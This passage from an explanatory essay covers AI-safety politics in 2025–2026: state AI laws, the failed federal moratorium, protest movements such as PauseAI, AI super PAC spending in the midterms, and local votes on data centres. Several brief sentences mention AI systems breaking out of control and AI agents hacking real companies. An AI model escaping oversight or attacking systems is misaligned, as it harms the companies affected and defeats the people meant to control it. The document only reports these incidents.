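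### How New York's law got weaker

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. In its original form, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

New York governors can wait until late in the year to sign a bill, and they often use the time to negotiate changes with its sponsors. This gives companies a second chance to lobby after the public vote, when few people are watching. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble SB 53. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

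This fit Culpepper's account of quiet politics almost exactly, but the sponsors still got some of what they wanted. The final law creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee AI developers, which California's law does not. Hochul also signed it about a week after President Trump issued an order against state AI laws, when a cautious governor might have waited. Business leaders would have easily forgiven her for refusing, so voters' dislike of unregulated AI may well have helped persuade her to sign.

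### The 99 to 1 vote

By then the companies wanted to block state AI laws nationwide, not just weaken bills one state at a time. In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. It passed by one vote, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the AI clause.

Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that companies offer the same model in every state, so 50 different sets of rules could be expensive to follow, especially for small firms. A large state like California could also set policy for people who can't vote there. But the House bill didn't replace the state laws with a federal one, so there might have been hardly any AI rules for up to a decade.

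Opposition to the moratorium came from both parties. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, along with child-safety groups, AI safety groups and musicians who wanted to keep Tennessee's law against voice cloning. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tried to save it by tying it to federal broadband money. He agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but she withdrew from the deal after a day of criticism. In the early hours of 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

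The vote count overstates how many senators objected. Cruz himself voted for removal because the deal had collapsed and opposing removal would have been futile. A day earlier, the result had looked uncertain and depended on Blackburn and a few other Republicans. Governors and attorneys general had their own powers to protect, and they can reach a senator far more easily than a worried parent can.

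Even so, this is probably the clearest American case of outside pressure changing a national decision on AI. The moratorium had already passed one chamber, the companies wanted it, and the Republican leadership was in a hurry to finish the bill. Blackburn agreed to a compromise, then changed her mind while critics were attacking it. Nobody can say whether the phone calls mattered more than the governors.

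The opponents also had an easier job than the supporters of SB 1047, because a bill has to survive every stage and its opponents need to win at only one. This had helped the industry in Sacramento, but in Washington the industry was the side that needed a bill to pass.

Late in 2025, House Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. In an executive order on 11 December, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the companies still needed Congress or the courts to override one. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a federal AI law that would override many state rules.

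### What campaigners want from Congress now

The AI breakouts of summer 2026 made a federal safety law seem more likely. On 16 September, 20 organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate, which was working on an AI framework. The organisations asked for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that leaves states free to add stricter rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

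The signers range from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They include all three groups that co-sponsored SB 1047 (Encode Justice is now Encode AI), and Bores signed as an individual. Two years after Newsom's veto, the signers are asking Congress for the independent audits that SB 53 left out. They also want standards that go further than SB 1047, which would have let developers write their own safety plans.

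The letter's signatories chose modest demands compared with the Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence, even though one of them, the Future of Life Institute, wants a prohibition. A senator who thinks a ban is absurd can still support audits. The signatories call their demands a minimum, so the institute can still ask for more.

The demand about state laws may be the hardest to win. Companies have much less reason to accept a strict federal law if they still have to follow state laws, so preemption is the obvious concession for senators to offer them. Whether campaigners should accept that trade depends on what they get in return. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require disclosure and carry small fines, so giving them up for real federal testing, with a regulator that could stop a release, might well reduce the risk. A federal version of SB 53 would gain campaigners very little, and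 preemption would stop states from responding to the next accident if Congress didn't.

Congress had not passed a general AI safety law or overridden state AI laws by the November elections. The bill that Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune backed in September goes well beyond any state law because it would let regulators block a model. Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors must start again. Democrats will then control the House, where the moratorium began, so another one is unlikely to pass there as a standalone bill. Trump can still veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

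## Protest and mass movements

AI protesters ask for more than lobbyists, who usually seek something a legislature might pass. The protesters most often call for a halt to the development of the most advanced systems, and hope that large enough crowds will make politicians consider it.

PauseAI, founded in 2023 and now active in more than 14 countries, wants a treaty that pauses frontier development and sets up an international agency to decide when it can safely resume. It forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI, a smaller American group, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Pull the Plug started in Britain at the end of 2025. *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, identifies the group's founders as Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor,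 and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The group campaigns against misinformation, surveillance and data centres, and wants ordinary citizens to have more say over AI.

A few activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike in 2025. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week, had been to a brief PauseAI protest and thought it too easy to ignore. He says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that you put pressure on a company "by actually being annoying". Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that the company would stop if the other developers did. By February 2026, PauseAI was citing Hassabis as a supporter of a pause in principle. The hunger strike may have helped, but an executive who doubts that every rival will stop gives up little by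 making such a promise.

### From two people to a thousand

The first PauseAI UK protest, outside DeepMind in 2023, had two participants, including its organiser, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). On 28 February 2026, PauseAI, Pull the Plug and others marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300 and called the march the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered "thousands", which suggests that participants' crowd estimates can be unreliable.

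Protesters have since held larger marches. About 1,000 people walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November 2026 to demand a pause, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds more along a similar route behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026). Several hundred gathered in Stockholm the same day, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026).

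American crowds have been smaller, even though most frontier developers are American. In March, nearly 200 people marched between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). On 17 September, nine days after Jacob Coxon's viral resignation from Anthropic, about two dozen people attended a rally outside a software conference in the city (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

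In Britain, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign in the days after Coxon's post, according to Foot. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the number of people who marched in November was at most 5% of the number who signed up.

PauseAI UK said in spring 2026 that attendance at its protests had been doubling about every seven months. Starting from 300 people in February, the forecast for *t* months later is

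300 × 2^(*t*/7).

The November march came 8.8 months later, so the forecast turnout was about 720 people. The actual turnout was 1,000, which implies a doubling time of about five months.

The trend is less certain than it looks here. PauseAI and Pull the Plug brought roughly equal numbers in February, so only about 150 people came with PauseAI. Counting only those 150, attendance doubled about every three months up to November. Earlier, it hardly grew, with about 20 people at a protest in late 2023 and about 20 at another in May 2024. Between the two London marches, AI agents hacked real companies and Coxon's post spread worldwide. Attendance seems to jump when something frightening happens, and fitting a curve to a few such jumps can produce almost any doubling time.

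PauseAI UK hopes one day to bring a million people to Westminster. That is 1,000 times the November crowd, or about ten doublings. Reaching it would take until September 2032 if the crowd doubled every seven months, or until early 2031 if it doubled every five. Some people think superintelligence could arrive sooner, within this decade. In PauseAI UK's own scenario, most of the million take to the street because of an AI catastrophe, so it doesn't rely on steady growth.

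### What rain reveals about protest

Large protests tend to happen where opinion is already shifting, so a politician who changes course after a march may be reacting to that shift rather than to the march. To separate the two effects, researchers need something that changes the size of a protest but has nothing to do with local politics, and rain is a good candidate.

Andreas Madestam and three colleagues used rainfall to estimate the effect of protests on votes in a 2013 study of the Tea Party, the conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. They compared counties where it rained that day with counties that stayed dry but had been just as likely to get rain. Nobody chose which counties got rain, so the difference between the two groups was close to random. For example, if rain kept 100 people at home in an average county, and Republicans later received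 1,000 fewer votes there, each missing protester would account for ten lost votes.

The study estimated that each additional protester led to between seven and fourteen additional Republican votes in the 2010 midterm elections. Counties where it didn't rain on the day of the rallies also had more Tea Party activity afterwards, and members of Congress from districts with larger rallies voted more conservatively. The rallies seem to have worked largely as recruiting events, where people met and then kept organising.

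The result depends on the assumption that rain affected the later votes only through the rallies. That is plausible for one afternoon's weather 18 months before an election, but the political scientist Jonathan Mellon has collected nearly 200 other ways weather might interfere with studies like this. Neighbouring counties also share the same weather, so hundreds of counties provide much less independent evidence than hundreds of unrelated observations would.

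AI marches in London have drawn a thousand people at most, while the Tea Party rallies drew hundreds of thousands. The AI marchers also have no party to vote for, as Tea Party supporters did. They are most likely to match the Tea Party in recruiting, which PauseAI UK tries to do by training volunteers and starting local groups.

Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near peaceful protests. Newspapers were more likely to write about civil rights after peaceful protests, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers. Newspapers wrote more about crime and disorder after protesters used violence.

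Wasow also used rain to estimate the effect of violent protest. After Martin Luther King was assassinated on 4 April 1968, riots broke out in many cities, but in fewer where it was raining. Comparing wetter and drier places, he estimated that the violence moved white voters towards the Republicans by between 1.5 and 7.9 percentage points, probably enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency that November. The range is wide, and the same objections to rain apply. His estimate for peaceful protest instead compares similar counties with and without protests nearby, so unmeasured differences between the counties could explain part of it.

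### The 3.5% rule

Activists often cite a finding by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth that no government had survived a nonviolent campaign that involved 3.5% of the population at its peak. In Britain that would be about 2.4 million people. The November march drew about 1,000.

But the rule has little bearing on campaigns for regulation. It came from data Chenoweth had collected with Maria Stephan on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all of which aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Crowds can topple a ruler when soldiers, police and civil servants stop obeying orders. An AI treaty, by contrast, needs a government that stays in office and officials who reliably carry out the treaty's inspections.

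Even for revolutions, Chenoweth has warned against treating the 3.5% figure as a law. Most of the successful campaigns never reached it, and later work identified two that failed despite exceeding it, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011. Few campaigns come near the threshold, so a movement that reaches it has probably already won over much of the country by other means, and the large turnout may be more a sign of that support than its cause.

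### Four earlier campaigns against technologies

**Genetically modified crops.** European campaigners had complained about genetic engineering since the 1980s with little response. Between 1996 and 1999, public opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Major British supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products, and the EU approved no new modified crops between late 1998 and 2004. By 2018, European farmers grew modified crops on roughly 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

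The protests against genetically modified food were often small. In one, activists dressed as superheroes occupied offices of the seed company Monsanto. But conditions favoured the campaigners. The "mad cow" crisis had recently destroyed many Europeans' trust in food regulators, Green parties sat in several governments, and shoppers lost almost nothing by giving up modified food. European rules also let a few sceptical governments block approvals for the whole bloc, so campaigners didn't have to win in every country.

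In February 1975, winegrowers and other residents occupied the site of a planned nuclear reactor at Wyhl in West Germany, and the utility never built it. The movement that followed helped create the German Green party, which entered the national government in 1998 and negotiated a phase-out. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. The accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima were also major reasons for the closures, as was cost. France had large protests too but still built dozens of reactors. Herbert Kitschelt, who compared the movements in four countries in 1986, attributed much of the difference to how open each country's political institutions were to outsiders.

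About a million people filled Central Park and the surrounding streets in New York on 12 June 1982 to demand a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution the next year, but neither country froze its arsenal. In 1987, the two countries agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit for persuading Ronald Reagan to negotiate. Others credit Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet economy, Reagan's own horror of nuclear war, or the American missiles that the protesters had tried to stop.

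**Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs).** Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. Governments agreed on worldwide cuts in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A marcher quoted by CiudadCCS in November 2026 cited the protocol as a model for banning superintelligence. It is an encouraging example of cooperation between states but a poor example of protest, because hardly anyone marched against CFCs and the largest producer, DuPont, accepted controls once it saw a market for substitutes.

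AI differs from these technologies in ways that mostly make the campaigners' task harder.

| Technology | Commercial stakes | Rivalry between states | Visibility of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified crops | High for a few seed companies, low for shoppers | Mostly about trade | Feared more than observed |
| Nuclear power | High for utilities, which had other fuels | Limited for civilian reactors | Accidents at known sites |
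| Nuclear weapons | High for arms makers, low for most businesses | Intense, between two governments | Known from Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| CFCs | A small share of DuPont's sales | Low | Instruments could measure the ozone loss |
| Frontier AI | The developers' main product, with a huge number of users | Intense, and private companies race as well | Hacks and breakouts so far, with the worst harms still hypothetical |

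Worldwide sales of genetically modified seed were about $2.3 billion in 1999. Britain's AI sector alone took in £33.6 billion in 2025, according to government figures quoted by CiudadCCS. OpenAI also has no substitute product to turn to, whereas DuPont could switch to another refrigerant. The nuclear freeze campaign faced a rivalry between states comparable to the one over AI, and it failed to win a freeze. Training runs are also harder to monitor than missile silos, which satellites could count, because a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre.

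The campaign against genetically modified crops kept the seeds out of European fields while American farmers went on planting them. A regional success like this would be no use for AI, because a European ban on advanced AI wouldn't protect Europe from a system that escaped in America. However, AI protesters can point to a series of real incidents, which the crop campaigners never had.

Researchers sometimes estimate how much of the credit for such changes belongs to protest. These figures are judgements, however precisely someone states them, because nobody can rerun Europe in 1998 with the mad cow crisis but without the protests.

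### Crowds or quiet experts

AI safety advocates disagree about whether a mass movement would help. For years most of them preferred what Transformer calls the "inside game", taking jobs at AI companies, government offices and think tanks and arguing for caution from there. Without a large march, a few dozen insiders who knew the subject helped set up Britain's AI Security Institute and get testing and transparency requirements into President Biden's 2023 executive order and the EU's AI Act.

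Anton Leicht, a researcher who opposes building a movement, expects a broad coalition to end up with crude slogans and unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, fears that people with a poor grasp of the problem would outnumber those who understand it, and cites the water use of data centres as an example of what the two groups can't agree on.

The February march gives them some support. Transformer found that the environment was one of the concerns marchers raised most, and that picture-book illustrators had come because AI companies were copying their work. One marcher, who wrote *thoughts on the pause ai protest* (2026), believed that superintelligence would kill everyone but was otherwise optimistic about AI and considered the worry about water "dumb". An organiser in Australia estimates that about half of the people who join PauseAI there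 care much less about extinction than about other problems. A government could satisfy many of these people with copyright payments and a water tax, which would make the march for a pause much smaller.

Lurken replies that campaigners don't have to choose between present and future harms. Maxime Fournes, head of PauseAI's global organisation, told the marchers that their different worries had all led to the same conclusion, "slow down". That may be enough agreement to delay something, but writing a treaty takes much more, as the Washington supporters of the Pro-Human Declaration found when Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other.

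Some critics worry that campaigners will build up political will, and that companies with better lobbyists will then use it to win rules that shut out smaller competitors while their own research continues under a safety exemption. American railway companies are said to have done something similar with the commission that Congress set up in 1887 to regulate them. PauseAI's organisers answer that a demand as specific as a pause is hard to twist, and that others could exploit public anger about AI even if nobody organised it. They are probably right about the anger, but the demand would be hard to twist only until negotiators started writing exemptions, which few protesters will read.

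Insider advocacy has also had failures. President Trump cancelled Biden's AI order, and the EU has postponed much of its AI Act. When a few officials arrange a rule, their successors can easily remove it because few voters will notice. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US also thinks that insiders trust the companies they deal with too much, and compares them to people who believed Exxon about the climate. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, says that some experts are simply rude about involving the public, but she takes more seriously their fear that AI would become a partisan issue.

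Having worked in environmental policy, De Simone shares that fear and wants PauseAI US to appeal equally to both parties. The protests in the Tea Party study worked by moving votes to one party, so a successful movement may find it hard to stay neutral. Pull the Plug, with its Extinction Rebellion co-founder and its emphasis on harm to marginalised groups, is unlikely to attract many conservatives. If Republicans came to see AI rules as a left-wing cause, campaigners in Washington could lose the allies who helped them defeat the ban on state AI laws in 2025.

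In practice the two strategies overlap. PauseAI UK, which spends only about £100,000 a year, has also gathered more than 60 politicians' signatures on a letter criticising DeepMind. Its director, Joseph Miller, takes hope from the British abolitionists, who used both mass petitions and allies in Parliament to fight an industry deeply embedded in the economy. But they needed 20 years to ban the slave trade and about 30 more to end slavery in most of the empire.

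### Radicals and violence

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a senior member of Stop AI allegedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Leicht sees this kind of association as a reason for respectable safety organisations to avoid protest altogether, since officials may not distinguish them from "perceived crackpot protesters".

Social scientists call the more confrontational part of a movement its radical flank. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested its effects by having people read about fictional climate and animal-rights groups. When one group used radical tactics, people supported the moderate group more, apparently because it looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect.

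A survey of about 1,400 British adults, published by Rogers and colleagues in 2024, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. After the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days, support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose by two or three percentage points. The rise was larger among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The survey had no control group, though, so other news that week could have contributed.

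Social Change Lab also credits Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021, with making home insulation a prominent issue that moderate groups could use. The protests were unpopular, and the group said it had failed. Energy prices were also rising steeply, which would have made people think about insulation anyway.

Radicals can also damage support for their own side. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that people who read about extreme protests, such as blocking roads or vandalism, identified less with the activists and became less supportive of their movement. Both findings can be true if a moderate group gains from the contrast while the wider cause loses. But to gain, the moderates have to look like a separate group. Even some people who follow AI safety closely treat PauseAI and PauseAI US as one organisation, though they are separate and have different leaders.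 A senator's assistant is unlikely to be better at telling PauseAI from Stop AI.

The evidence on violence is less favorable to radicals, though there are exceptions. Ryan Enos and colleagues found that local voters became more supportive of spending on public schools after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, the opposite of the backlash Wasow had found for 1968. Los Angeles is a liberal city, and many residents saw the riot as a response to a real injustice, the acquittal of police officers filmed beating Rodney King. An attack on an AI researcher over a catastrophe that hasn't happened would be much harder to excuse.

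It would also endanger the AI company employees the movement most depends on. Employees leaked the warnings that OpenAI's executives had dismissed, and Coxon's resignation brought PauseAI more recruits than any march. If staff came to fear protesters, fewer would talk to anyone who sounded like a protester.

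## Elections, campaign money and local votes

Voters can remove a politician whose position on AI they dislike, so elections put more pressure on politicians than petitions or marches do. Candidates take positions and groups pay for advertising, but the winners largely have to guess what voters wanted, because a vote for a senator also reflects views on prices, immigration, the war with Iran and other issues. A winner can easily mistake a vote about grocery bills for a demand for AI rules, or overlook a real demand.

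Elections have some of their effect before anyone votes. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic campaign adviser, observed that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both grew more sceptical of data centres as the midterms of 3 November 2026 approached (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Mamo hadn't seen their private polling, but he took the shift as a sign of growing public resistance. Abbott still lost his election, and Shapiro won.

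### What the AI super PACs got for their money

AI money mostly reached these elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts their total spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,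 gave Public First $1 million, and that the company gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it was spent on elections.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, in June's Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42% of everything the two networks spent in primaries. Bores lost even though Public First outspent its rival by nearly two to one. But Micah Lasher, who beat him, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's money didn't produce a friendly winner either. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

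Leading the Future followed a model from the cryptocurrency industry, in which a group builds up a huge fund, uses some of it to defeat a few critics, and gives smaller sums to friendly candidates in both parties. Most of the benefit should come from politicians the group never attacks, because they have seen what happened to the others. This works only if politicians believe that the money decides elections.

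They have less reason to believe it now. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The table shows some of the races in which AI groups spent money. Most of its data comes from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

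| Race | AI groups' spending | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: over $4 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost |
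| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants more regulation: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

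The Republican lost in six of the seven races, whichever side of the AI industry had paid. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had also backed a losing Republican. The crypto groups did badly too, after spending more than $170 million (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). Their largest target, Sherrod Brown of Ohio, won despite more than $64 million in crypto spending against him. The simplest explanation for most of these results is that both industries had backed Republicans in a very good year for Democrats.

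The money may still have been useful. White's tracker, *Election results*, shows that AI and crypto groups got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, although many of their candidates would have won anyway. Even a new member in a safe seat may feel grateful for the support, and may sit on the committee that writes an AI bill.

The sums were also small for a congressional election. Outside groups spent $3.2 billion on 353 general election races, according to PaidForPolitics' *2026 election results and the money behind them* (2026). Leading the Future's $10 million was about 0.3% of that total. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million just on advertisements against data centres.

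### "Data Center Darline"

Leading the Future committed more money to South Carolina's Senate race than to any other competitive general-election race, though Democrats had not won a Senate election there since 1998. Senator Lindsey Graham died in July 2026, a month after winning the Republican nomination for another term. The governor appointed Graham's sister Darline, a former commissioner at the state's agency for the blind, to the seat. She then won a runoff for the nomination with President Trump's endorsement. Axios' *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP Senate runoff* (2026) called her the heavy favourite against Annie Andrews, a paediatrician.

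After Graham said in a debate, "We have to have data centers", Andrews's campaign turned the remark into a nickname and a website, *Data Center Darline* (2026). The site accuses Graham of supporting nearly $70 billion in tax breaks for data centres and warns of higher electricity and water bills. It also says that a super PAC with money from Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz had spent over $1.1 million on her. By election day, estimates of that spending ranged from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. The money may well have hurt Graham, because each new payment gave Andrews more evidence for her accusation.

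Andrews called for a two-year moratorium on data centres and a local veto over them. "If a community says no, the answer is no," she said, according to WSOC TV's *Data center debate continues following Andrews’ victory in South Carolina* (2026). Graham replied that the industry mattered to American competitiveness. Andrews won 51.1% to 46.6%.

Other races on the same ballot help separate the effect of the national swing from factors specific to the Senate race. Trump had carried South Carolina by 18 points in 2024. In November 2026 the Democratic candidate for governor lost by only 4.5 points and the candidate for attorney general by 4.7. The swing explains why the Senate race was close, but probably not why Andrews won it by 4.5 points, nine points better than her party's candidate for governor.

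Graham's inexperience, as well as data centres, helps explain those nine points. News From The States (2026) reported that Trump's support had helped her overcome criticism on this point in the runoff, but the criticism persisted when she faced a Democrat. Andrews won by 91,810 votes, so Graham needed about 46,000 people, or 2.2% of those who voted, to switch. Some voters had AI in mind. Preston Stegall, a creative professional in Rock Hill, told WSOC TV that he was "avidly opposed to AI and data centers", but nobody knows whether there were 46,000 like him. The campaign was also about bills, water and donors, so even a decisive data-centre vote would be weak evidence of demand for safety tests.

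### Thirteen of fifteen

Newsweek tried to measure the effect across Congress by scoring every sitting member from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). Its article *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted the boosters among incumbents who had lost by the morning after the election. They made up 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans and two of the five defeated Republican senators. The article gives the share among senators as 60%, which is correct only if Graham counts as a third booster because of her donations.

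Thirteen of 15 looks damning, but it means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who were at risk. Suppose that share was half and that AI had no effect on who lost. The chance of finding at least 13 boosters among 15 losers would then be

(105 + 15 + 1) / 2¹⁵ ≈ 0.004,

or 0.4%, and Newsweek would have found something remarkable. If the share was 85%, the expected number is 12.75, and 13 is no surprise at all.

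The scores suggest that data-centre supporters lost because of a general swing against Republicans. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, so any such swing would remove many supporters. This one was large: two days after the election, Democrats had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, and Republicans had not increased their numbers in any chamber. A fairer test would compare Republicans who supported data centres with other Republicans in similar districts.

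### Forty of forty-one, and one per cent

The local results are much harder to attribute to party. Voters in ten states decided 41 local contests about data centres on the same day, and the side that opposed development won 40. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 27 restrictive measures that passed, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Voters also rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and some other developments.

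A week later the Republican polling firm Cygnal seemed to find the opposite. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said in the webinar Mills describes that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

Both results can be true of the same person. A voter in Ohio might prefer the Democratic Senate candidate by 3 points on data centres but the Republican by 10 points on everything else. The Republican is ahead by 7 overall, so the voter chooses the Republican and honestly tells a pollster that AI didn't drive the decision. The same ballot has a measure to ban data centres in the town. The 10 points from other issues don't affect that choice, so the voter supports the ban.

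Winning a direct vote therefore requires majority support, but the issue needs hardly any national salience. Gallup had already found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the local votes, as one would expect when the ballot carries no party labels.

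A small number of people can also force and win a local vote. Residents of Wilmington, Ohio, forced a referendum on rezoning four parcels of land for a $6 billion data centre, and stopped the rezoning. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, they needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35% of the votes cast there in the last election for governor. That implies about 3,200 voters, so at the same turnout roughly 1,600 could stop the project.

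The 40-to-1 result exaggerates national feeling, because these places weren't a random sample. Many of the measures reached the ballot because residents had already organised against a project. Ohio alone had 21 of the 41 contests (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), and four of those were over the Wilmington parcels. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding.

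Data centres look far more important in other post-election polls than in Cygnal's. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue for them. As in the polls before the election, voters can call many issues important but can rank only one first. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters in a poll commissioned by Climate Power, an environmental group. The sponsor wanted such a result, and an advantage on an issue doesn't show that anyone switched parties over it.

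### Does stopping a data centre make AI safer?

Campaigners who want to slow frontier AI have reason to welcome local votes against data centers. Developers need enormous amounts of computing power to train their models. If they can't build data centers, they have to train more slowly or pay more, and governments get extra time to write rules.

The equally obvious reply is that the company will build somewhere else. Suppose a developer has five possible sites and each town has a 50% chance of blocking it. The chance that at least one accepts is

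1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97,

so the bans would achieve almost nothing beyond a longer search. But at a 90% chance of refusal, the figure falls to 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. Displacement is a strong objection while opposition is patchy and a weaker one as it spreads. A state moratorium would also close every site in the state at once.

Companies can also go abroad, which could make matters worse, because an American regulator can inspect a data centre in Ohio, or order it to shut down in an emergency, much more easily than one overseas. A shortage of computing power would not necessarily slow the riskiest work either. A developer might ration computing power for its customers, or for its own safety researchers, before it delayed its next model.

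Andrews argues instead that a moratorium would let communities negotiate with "very wealthy, powerful corporations". Some of the new measures do give them bargaining power. Grove City, Ohio, will put a development to a vote if it covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts or needs over half a million gallons of water daily. Perry, Ohio, will require financial guarantees from large data centres that seek certain tax incentives. A town could in principle also ask for independent safety tests, but it has no staff to judge them and its residents have more pressing demands.

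Those demands are mostly about the effects of living near a data centre. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and a fight that Black environmental organisers have waged for years. In Monterey Park, California, which banned data centres in June, residents feared noise, dirty air and higher electricity rates, according to the magazine Governing. A company could satisfy many of these people by paying for its own power plant and recycling its water, without making its models any safer.

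Persily thinks that broader anxieties about AI also affect how people see data centres. In Buchanan's focus groups, participants called them "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Mamo heard from voters who felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, though they weren't angry about any one thing AI had done. Better plumbing at data centres won't settle these worries, and safety campaigners have a reasonable chance of reaching the people who hold them.

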